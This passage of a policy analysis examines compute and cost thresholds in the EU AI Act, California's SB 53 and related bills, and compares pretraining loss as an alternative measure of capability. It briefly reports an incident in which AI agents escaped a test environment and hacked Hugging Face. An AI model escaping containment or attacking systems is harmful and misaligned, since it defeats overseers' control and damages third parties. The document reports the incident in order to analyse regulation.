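Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would instead count the compute used to generate data if the data depends on the current state of the model in training. For example, AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. They would count the search because it was useful mainly to that version of the model. They would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that any developer could reuse, even if the data was private. A developer couldn't avoid this test by publishing the data, but the test would miss much of the help a small model gets from text written by a larger one.

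For distillation, the guidelines count the operations used to generate private data with the teacher, but not those used to train the teacher. The student in the earlier example, with 10^24 operations of its own, would have a total of 1.8 × 10^25 and fall under the presumption. Because a larger teacher uses more operations per token, the count rises with the teacher's size, which is a rough guide to its quality, but the count doesn't reflect how long the teacher trained.

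Providers can also exclude failed experiments and exploratory research if the model benefits only from what people learned from them. This exclusion is practical because a company's research would be hard to divide among its models. But it lets a developer with a large research programme get more capability from each counted operation, which makes Lewbel's condition that efficiency be independent of scale less likely to hold. The exclusion probably does little damage to the threshold, because the companies with the largest research budgets usually train models well above 10^25 operations.

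Testing a model doesn't count either, unless it improves the model. This is right for predicting capability, and it also avoids discouraging safety tests.

When a developer merges several models, the guidelines count the compute behind all the merged parameters. Ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would total 10^26, although the merged model may be little better than the best of the ten. For some combinations, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, though they concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission's method overstates capability, but a provider can point this out in a rebuttal, whereas if the method understated capability, the Commission would have to find the model on its own.

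### The permitted error

Providers can use any estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A run that took almost 1.3 × 10^25 operations could therefore appear in a provider's records as just under 10^25. This error is small compared with the 41-fold spread in efficiency between models, so it hardly affects predictions of capability, but it can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Epoch AI's list includes six models with estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25.

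A provider must give its best estimate of training compute rather than choose a convenient figure within the margin, and it must document its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also keep monitoring the total after training starts, because its own later fine-tuning counts towards that total.

### Modifying another company's model

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original total is unknown and the model is in the systemic-risk category, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning therefore does not trigger these duties.

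The limit is relative because, by the rule of thumb, training a larger model on the same amount of text takes proportionally more operations. This treats small and large models alike, but it rests on the assumption that an operation of fine-tuning changes a model about as much as an operation of pretraining. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took at most about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, yet it more than quadrupled the model's score on a mathematics competition. Another company could have done the same to DeepSeek-V3 without reaching the limit. The Commission could still reach a different conclusion, because it calls the limit indicative and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

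There also seems to be a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but neither company would have to notify the Commission under the numerical criteria, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring notification once the original and added compute together will exceed the threshold, which would close the gap.

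### The Joint Research Centre's study

Erben and colleagues advise raising the threshold to 10^26. Their study gives the view of outside experts, not the Commission's position. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would instead use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That approach fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which also depends on the most advanced models of the time.

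Under Erben and colleagues' adjustment framework, the regulator first decides how many models it can assess properly, then sets a threshold that should catch about that many until the next review. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for a doubling. If evaluations keep finding little risk, the regulator raises the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason for lowering the threshold, but Erben and colleagues treat doing so as a last resort because it could bring in many old models.

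Erben and colleagues compare several ways to adjust the threshold. One is to keep it at a tenth of the largest known training run. After Grok-3, that would have been 4.6 × 10^25 operations. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with numerical estimates, only six reach that level. But a developer couldn't be sure of its legal position in advance, since a rival's announcement might move the threshold. They prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with reviews twice a year.

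They identify two developments that could defeat this approach. Algorithms might improve faster than training compute grows, or developers might keep improving old base models with little extra compute. They saw no sign of the second when they wrote. GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, has since made the second look more plausible.

### Checking the totals

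A regulator has to detect both false totals and undeclared training runs. For false totals, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate based on chips with the one based on the model's design, and treating a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This test would miss a provider who reported 9 × 10^24 operations for a run of 5 × 10^25, an error of less than a factor of six. An estimate from energy use could provide another check, but a provider who falsified all the records consistently could still pass.

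Cloud companies' billing records offer an independent check, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need other governments' help or voluntary disclosure. Some developers own their data centres, so their records aren't independent.

To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify large customers, keep a map of large computing clusters and protect whistleblowers. They could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Because efficiency varies so much, many of these models would turn out to have been trained efficiently and reported honestly. The search would still be worthwhile, because the Commission needs to find efficient models below the threshold in order to designate them.

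### How many models exceed the threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It classed ten of the 33 as speculative. When developers disclosed too little, it often estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, about a sixtieth of the outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues used.

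Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023 to project how later releases would be distributed by training compute, then counted those above each threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models and how many of them come close to the largest. Its range reflects a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

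| Source and date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI's projection, start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI's projection, 2030 | not given | 235 (61–528) |

No public count for 2026 appears to exist, so the forecasts' accuracy is not yet known. To reach Kumar and Manning's median of 77, developers would have had to release 44 more models above 10^25 in the 18 months after Epoch AI's list, about twice the earlier monthly rate. If all 22 uncertain models were already above the threshold, 22 new releases would have been enough. Erben and colleagues were much less certain. Their projections for three dates from August 2025 to August 2026 spanned 25 to 2,007 models.

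In all the forecasts, a fixed threshold covers more and more models. The number covered would be much steadier if the threshold were set at a tenth of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, and Epoch AI's main scenario has 11 in 2030. Those numbers are close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues would examine.

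### The rule during 2026

The threshold did not change in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that year through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes changes mainly to the timetable and the rules for high-risk systems. In August, the Center for Data Innovation still gave 10^25 as the European threshold. The Commission doesn't appear to have revised its counting guidelines.

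Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to most of the models on Epoch AI's list.

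*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter from civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who want the EU to be able to check providers' compute figures itself.

No provider appears to have rebutted the presumption so far, but this is only weak evidence that none has tried, because the Commission keeps providers' confidential information secret. If many do try, the Commission's capacity could become a problem. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, there would be about two models above the threshold for each staff member, in addition to any search for dangerous models below it.

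## California's line at 10^26 operations and the Claude models below it

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, classifies a model solely by whether its training took more than 10^26 operations. The European Commission can consider a provider's objections and designate a model that falls below its threshold, but California officials have neither power.

The law covers only general-purpose models. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, lists three requirements besides compute. The model must be trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output and suited to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside the law at any size.

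### A rule in two variables

Under the law's definitions, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have some basic duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

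| Developer's largest training run | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations or fewer | no duties | no duties |
| More than 10^26 operations | basic duties | basic and heavier duties |

The revenue test was a late addition to the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that in July 2025 the draft defined a large developer by compute alone. A committee analysis published by the California Legislature quotes an argument for the bill that companies above 10^26 operations "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their models. At that level of spending, the compute threshold alone would have kept small firms out. As chips get cheaper, many more developers will be able to afford to train very large models within a few years, and the revenue test protects the small companies among them.

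The revenue test can't extend the heavier duties to capable models below the compute threshold, because a developer has to meet both tests before those duties apply. A company with billions in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if its largest run took 9 × 10^25 operations. Adding the revenue test reduces the number of models the law covers by mistake, but it may also increase the number it misses.

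Revenue is also a weak indicator of danger. A start-up that has raised $2 billion but has no revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and have only the basic duties.

### What goes into the total

The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Someone who fine-tunes another company's very large model therefore doesn't seem to qualify. This spares many small firms, but it also means two companies can together exceed the threshold without either having duties. The European guidelines have a smaller version of this gap, because the second company takes on duties once it adds more than a third of the original compute, rather than the 10^26 operations it would apparently have to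 exceed on its own in California.

California's definition doesn't mention compute used to generate training data or to train a teacher model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to generate text with its larger model, then another 6 × 10^25 to train a new model on that text. Under the European guidelines, the developer would count both if the text was private, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. In California, it could reasonably report only the 6 × 10^25 used to train the new model and stay below the 10^26 threshold.

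New York and Illinois share this threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe both states' laws as inspired by SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A single threshold helps companies plan, but a capable model just below it falls outside all three laws.

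### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how many of the best models were below 10^26. On December 4, Anthropic published its record of pretraining losses, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented as a contribution to a debate about slowing AI development. In a related post, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so it covers the main stages that California counts.

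Anthropic's "most" allows for exceptions, but the company didn't say which models were below the line or give a total for any of them. It also didn't explain how it counted operations, so outsiders can't tell whether the totals include generating synthetic data, training teacher models or recomputing intermediate values to save memory. Vladimir Nesov, whose revised estimates for some Claude models imply about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably is too. He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the line, and possibly Opus 5.0.

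SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If Anthropic's description of its models is right, some frontier models were below the threshold in the law's first year in force, so the definition did not meet that standard.

The law probably still covers Anthropic itself. If Nesov is right about Mythos or Fable, the company is a frontier developer, and its revenue easily passes the second test. But many of the duties apply to particular frontier models. Risk summaries about internal use, for example, cover only models above the threshold, so for the rest the state depends on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risk that lawmakers can use later. If so, the main consequence of missing a capable model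 is that the state learns less about it.

The consequences for other developers depend on how Anthropic kept its totals so low. If it used better training methods, rivals may soon do the same, and more frontier models will fall below the line. But Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may be partly the result of distillation, meaning further training on the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. If so, its total would be low partly because Mythos 5 had already used a lot of compute, and a company without a similar model couldn't get the same result with the same compute as Opus 4.8.

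Nesov also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI keep training the same base model between releases, and that Opus 5.0 may be an earlier version of Opus 5.5. California adds later training to the original run's total, so such a series can cross the threshold partway through. If the first release took 6 × 10^25 operations and each later one adds 2.5 × 10^25, the second is below the threshold at 8.5 × 10^25, and the third, which may be only slightly better, is above it at 1.1 × 10^26.

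### How unlikely the misses were

We can use the earlier model of errors to judge whether the threshold failed by chance or was badly placed, but we first need a compute figure for a typical leading model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). With the 4.3-fold spread in efficiency from Mertens and colleagues' data, a run just below 10^26 has about a 6% chance of matching a typical run at 10^27.

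Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic trained eight models just below the threshold and two of them matched the leaders. If each model's efficiency were an independent draw from the general distribution, the chance of at least two matches would be about 7%. If Anthropic typically gets three times as much from its compute as other developers, each model's chance of matching the leaders rises to 20%, and the chance of at least two matches rises to about 51%. The disclosure would be about seven times as likely under the second assumption as under the first.

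Anthropic didn't say how many models there were, so the exact ratio means little. But the disclosure is some evidence that misses cluster within efficient companies, as one would expect given the large differences Mertens and colleagues found between developers. A regulator can't treat such misses as random errors that affect every company equally.

The table shows the chance that a model trained with compute just below each threshold matches a typical leading model trained with 10^27 operations, depending on how efficient its developer usually is.

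| Threshold | Typical developer | Three times as efficient | Ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 0.8% | 5% | 20% |
| 10^25 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 6% |

For a developer ten times as efficient as usual, a threshold of 10^26 is no better than a coin toss at identifying these models. A threshold of 10^25 would miss about one in seventeen of those just below the line. The calculation assumes Sacks's figure is right. If leading models typically take only 3 × 10^26 operations to train, models below 10^26 match them much more often, and the case against the current threshold is stronger.

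These percentages compare models with the current leaders, not with a fixed level of danger. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a typical run in December 2026 needs only about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to match a run of 10^26 from the month Newsom signed the law. Nesov similarly calculates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26. The state laws apply only above 10^26, so they would not cover a model with exactly that total.

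The disclosure also worried people who want international limits on AI. backslashN points out that many proposed agreements rely on inspectors watching the largest clusters of chips, and that low training totals make it easier for an unmonitored group to catch up. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, which the disclosure doesn't show.

### The Hugging Face attack and the November report

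A more public failure of SB 53 had little to do with compute. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's view that the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. That threshold concerns the type of incident, so lowering the law's compute threshold would not have made this one reportable.

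Reactions to the attack have still changed the debate about which models the law should cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, although it had opposed the law. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, Newsom cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The order led to a report on new safety rules.

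California's Government Operations Agency published that report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18 after consulting four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and develop ways to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

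LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) focuses on the shutdown power, but the phrase "all AI companies" matters more for a compute threshold. Standards that applied to every developer would need no threshold. A short list of basic precautions might apply to everyone. But independent testing throughout training would be a heavy burden for a student project, so the state would probably still need some measure of size to decide who has to pay for it.

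If California adds hacking by AI agents to its list of reportable incidents but still requires reports only for frontier models, an attack by a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold, could go unreported.

### The Department of Technology's review

The California Legislature expected the definitions in *California SB 53* (2025) to become outdated. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold by a delegated act.

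The department must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and repeat the review every year. It accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, but doesn't appear to have published a recommendation yet. It has to consider comments from interested groups and international and federal thresholds, and align California's definitions with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. It also has to consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

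None of these criteria concerns whether the definition covers the right models. That falls under the department's general instruction to keep the definition at the frontier and in line with the scientific literature, which can conflict with the criteria. A capability test would be more likely to cover the Claude models below 10^26, but a developer couldn't run it before training. A lower compute threshold would be as simple as the present one and might cover them too, but it would also include more models that are far from the frontier.

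The public can't easily verify training compute because it can't see the records that an inspector would use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current models and that none meets it, while Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Because published estimates differ this much, the department may need to recommend audits or disclosure of compute totals along with any new threshold.

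### Moving the line to 10^25

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for federal legislation on AI safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. On November 30, after Amodei's appeal, Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He argued that it was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, so rules meant for those models would also apply to developers of much weaker ones. Large companies would gain an advantage because they could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers.

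An audit or a resident evaluator costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's budget. The lower threshold would cover about three times as many models as the higher one at the end of 2026, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. Some of the additional models would be inefficient or old, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

Sacks's hundredfold gap looks too large after McCandlish's disclosure four days later. Claude models near the frontier were trained with no more than 10^26 operations, at most ten times the proposed threshold, and "considerably less" compute would put some of them even closer to it. A threshold high enough to leave a wide margin below 10^27 would exclude these models along with the weaker ones.

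The firms affected would also not be very small. Judging by DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 8.5 million chip-hours on similar hardware, which would cost about $17 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, before salaries and experiments. Independent developers who adapt existing models would normally use far less compute, and if the federal law copied California's definition of a frontier developer, it would count only the compute they used themselves. But such a run will cost less as chips improve, so Sacks's objection will become stronger if the threshold stays at 10^25 for many years.

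Adding company size as a second variable answers most of the objection about cost. If only large companies have the heavier duties, lowering the compute threshold adds only basic duties for everyone else. The threshold can then be low enough to cover efficient models from rich companies without requiring start-ups to have resident evaluators. Sacks could still object to the basic duties, but his argument about fixed costs is much weaker when applied to them.

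On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a rule of this kind in AB 1, a bill to amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25. According to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the strongest requirements, including evaluators assigned by the state, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for frontier AI. The bill would also make the summer's loss-of-control incidents reportable. Bauer-Kahan calls it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack met the existing law's reporting threshold, a less definite position than the state's.

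Research spending is a better second test than revenue for this purpose. The start-up with $2 billion and no sales would have the heavier duties once it spent enough on research. A company that trained one model for $17 million and spent $50 million on research in total would have only the basic duties. A Claude model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the law, and Anthropic would almost certainly have the heavier duties.

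Mowshowitz expects critics to say that AB 1 and a stricter companion bill, SB 27, favour the leading companies by burdening their rivals. He replies that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier companies and would therefore put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. His argument is convincing for evaluators and limits on self-improving AI, which both bills direct at the largest developers. It is less convincing for the paperwork required of every developer above 10^25 operations, although Bauer-Kahan's spending test keeps that part small.

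Lowering the threshold tenfold would also be only a temporary fix. At the threefold annual rate, it would offset about two years of progress, so the Department of Technology would face the same problem again by early 2029.

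## Money or pretraining loss in place of operations

AB 1 would use research spending to identify the companies it regulates most heavily. Earlier bills used money to classify the models themselves. The composite commodity theorem gives some support to using money as the measure, because the total it defines is spending rather than operations.

### The $100 million tests

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to price the computing at average cloud rates at the start of training, regardless of what they paid. New York's legislature used the same two thresholds in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. In March 2026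 the legislature removed the cost floor and the distillation clause but kept the operation count.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations. It applies to developers whose computing for foundation models (large general-purpose models) cost at least $100 million over 12 months. A company that trained ten models for $12 million each in that period would be covered, but none of them would have met the cost test in SB 1047.

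SB 1047 covered a model only if it met both the compute and cost thresholds, so the cost threshold could only exclude models. It was meant to protect small companies. A cost threshold does not address the objection in Newsom's veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### What 10^26 operations cost

The table shows the cost of a run of 10^26 operations on each of two NVIDIA chips from the earlier comparison, assuming the chips reach 40% of their peak speed. The rental prices are illustrative.

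| Chip and number format | Chip-hours | Rent per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | $4 | $278 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 69 million | $2 | $139 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2 | $69 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 17 million | $8 | $139 million |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 4 million | $8 | $32 million |

All five runs use the same number of operations and would produce nearly equally capable models, but only three cost more than $100 million. In practice, the savings from 8-bit arithmetic would be smaller than these peak speeds imply.

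SB 1047 also departed from the theorem by using the prices on the day training began instead of fixed base prices. If all rents halve, a run's cost under the bill halves too, but its total at base prices doesn't change. A legislature could correct for this by dividing the cost by a price index for computing. SB 1047 would instead have adjusted its $100 million threshold for general inflation, raising it even as computing got cheaper. At the prices in the last row, $100 million buys 3.1 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have tripled the effective threshold.

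Even a good index can't be accurate for both 16-bit and 8-bit training when their relative prices change. In the table, moving from an H100 at $2 to a Rubin at $8 leaves the cost of 16-bit training unchanged and cuts the cost of 8-bit training by more than half.

The cost of a run also depends on whether the company owns its chips. Suppose a company owns its H100s and they cost it $1.20 an hour, including power and buildings. It would record a cost of $83 million for the 16-bit run, while a rival who rents the same chips at $2 an hour would pay $139 million. Pricing both runs at cloud rates, as SB 1047 did, removes the difference. This works for any chip that somebody rents out, but a company that designs chips purely for its own use would have to argue about what they would have rented for.

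### What a cost line catches

Money is easier to check than operations in one respect. In the earlier example of 10,000 Rubin chips running for 60 days, an inspector who didn't know the number format could get the operation total wrong by a factor of more than four. The inspector could use the same records to calculate 14.4 million chip-hours, or $115 million at $8 an hour, without knowing the number format or utilisation. The price is harder to establish, because cloud companies give large customers discounts and charge more per hour for hourly rentals than for two-year contracts. A developer near the threshold therefore has some room to choose what counts as the "average" price.

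However, the cost of a training run has the same main defect as the operation count as a predictor of capability. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B had similar scores, but Llama used about eleven times as many operations, and its chip-hours cost about eleven times as much ($62 million versus $5.6 million, at $2 an hour). Both models are below the 10^26-operation threshold and well below the $100 million one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also below both, since Anthropic said that it was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

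New York's distillation clause was meant to cover some cheap but capable models based on their origin. In the earlier example of a student trained with 10^24 operations, the student's own training costs about $1.4 million at 16-bit H100 prices, which is below the clause's $5 million threshold. Adding the cost of the teacher's outputs raises the total to about $25 million, so the clause would have covered this student only if the law counted those outputs.

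A broader measure of spending that includes researchers' pay could work better. If a developer pays researchers $50 million to find a method that saves $50 million of computing, its operation count falls but its total spending doesn't change. Total research spending therefore reflects some of the efficiency gains that an operation count misses, which also favours AB 1's second test. But the prices of research and computing don't move together, since researchers' pay has risen while operations have become cheaper, and accountants would have to divide the cost of shared research among models. Spending is a better guide to which companies can afford heavy duties than to which models need them.

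### OpenAI's proposal

Pretraining loss is a bigger change, because it measures the trained model instead of what went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI companies should use it to compare their models and agree on safety standards. He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

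Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The tester runs the model on text it hasn't trained on and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. A token that the model thought 50% likely contributes 0.69, one that it thought 10% likely contributes 2.3, and one that it was certain of contributes 0.

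GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 had about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

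### Why loss absorbs differences in training

Pretraining loss already reflects any effect that chips, number formats, algorithms, model size and text quality have on how well a model predicts. A regulator using a loss threshold would therefore not need weights for 8-bit operations or an effective-compute factor for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same loss on held-out text, so a loss threshold would almost always put them on the same side. It would also treat a small model trained on a great deal of text the same as a compute-optimal model that reached the same loss with far less compute.

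For loss to replace these details in a law, it also has to be a sufficient statistic for capability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this on models pretrained with different sizes and amounts of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, and some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level. This is close to what a threshold requires, but the models all used the same source of text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and type of network, and competing companies share none of these.

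Training compute sometimes predicts benchmark accuracy better than pretraining loss does, even before any later training. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy directly from the training budget. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, this extrapolated better than the earlier approach of predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss. Compute may therefore be enough for forecasting when one developer follows one recipe. Loss predicts better when recipes differ, as they do among the models a law has to classify.

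Another advantage of loss is that a regulator can choose the test text. A regulator worried about virology, for example, could measure loss on virology papers, as Rathi and Radford did on medical text.

### A sevenfold acceleration

OpenAI's figures also suggest how quickly models could reach a loss limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

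The factor of seven needs some care, because the first line averages over a sharp drop and a long stall, and any recovery would look steep next to the stall. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, more than the fitted line gives for the whole period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

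gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation of this kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it already had. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and shouldn't last. gw presents this as the explanation to beat rather than as established fact, and I would give it considerable weight on the timing alone: the break coincides with the model that OpenAI's president described as the product of two years' research.

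The measurements have limits too. The test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and newer models may predict it better mainly because they trained on more code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

Indices of finished models' capabilities show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model predicts the next token, while the indices test models that can reason at length. Capability could therefore have risen steadily while pretraining stalled, as models learned to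 use long reasoning better. METR describes this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Anthropic published its own pretraining losses in December in reply to Pachocki. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The table combines his figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores are on a similar scale.

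| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in pretraining loss but by 22 points in capability. That is more than a year and a half of progress at the rate the best models have improved since September 2024, about 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for a threshold, because a loss threshold of 0.89 would have covered it but missed o1 and o3, which were more capable. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's scores but differ little in pretraining loss.

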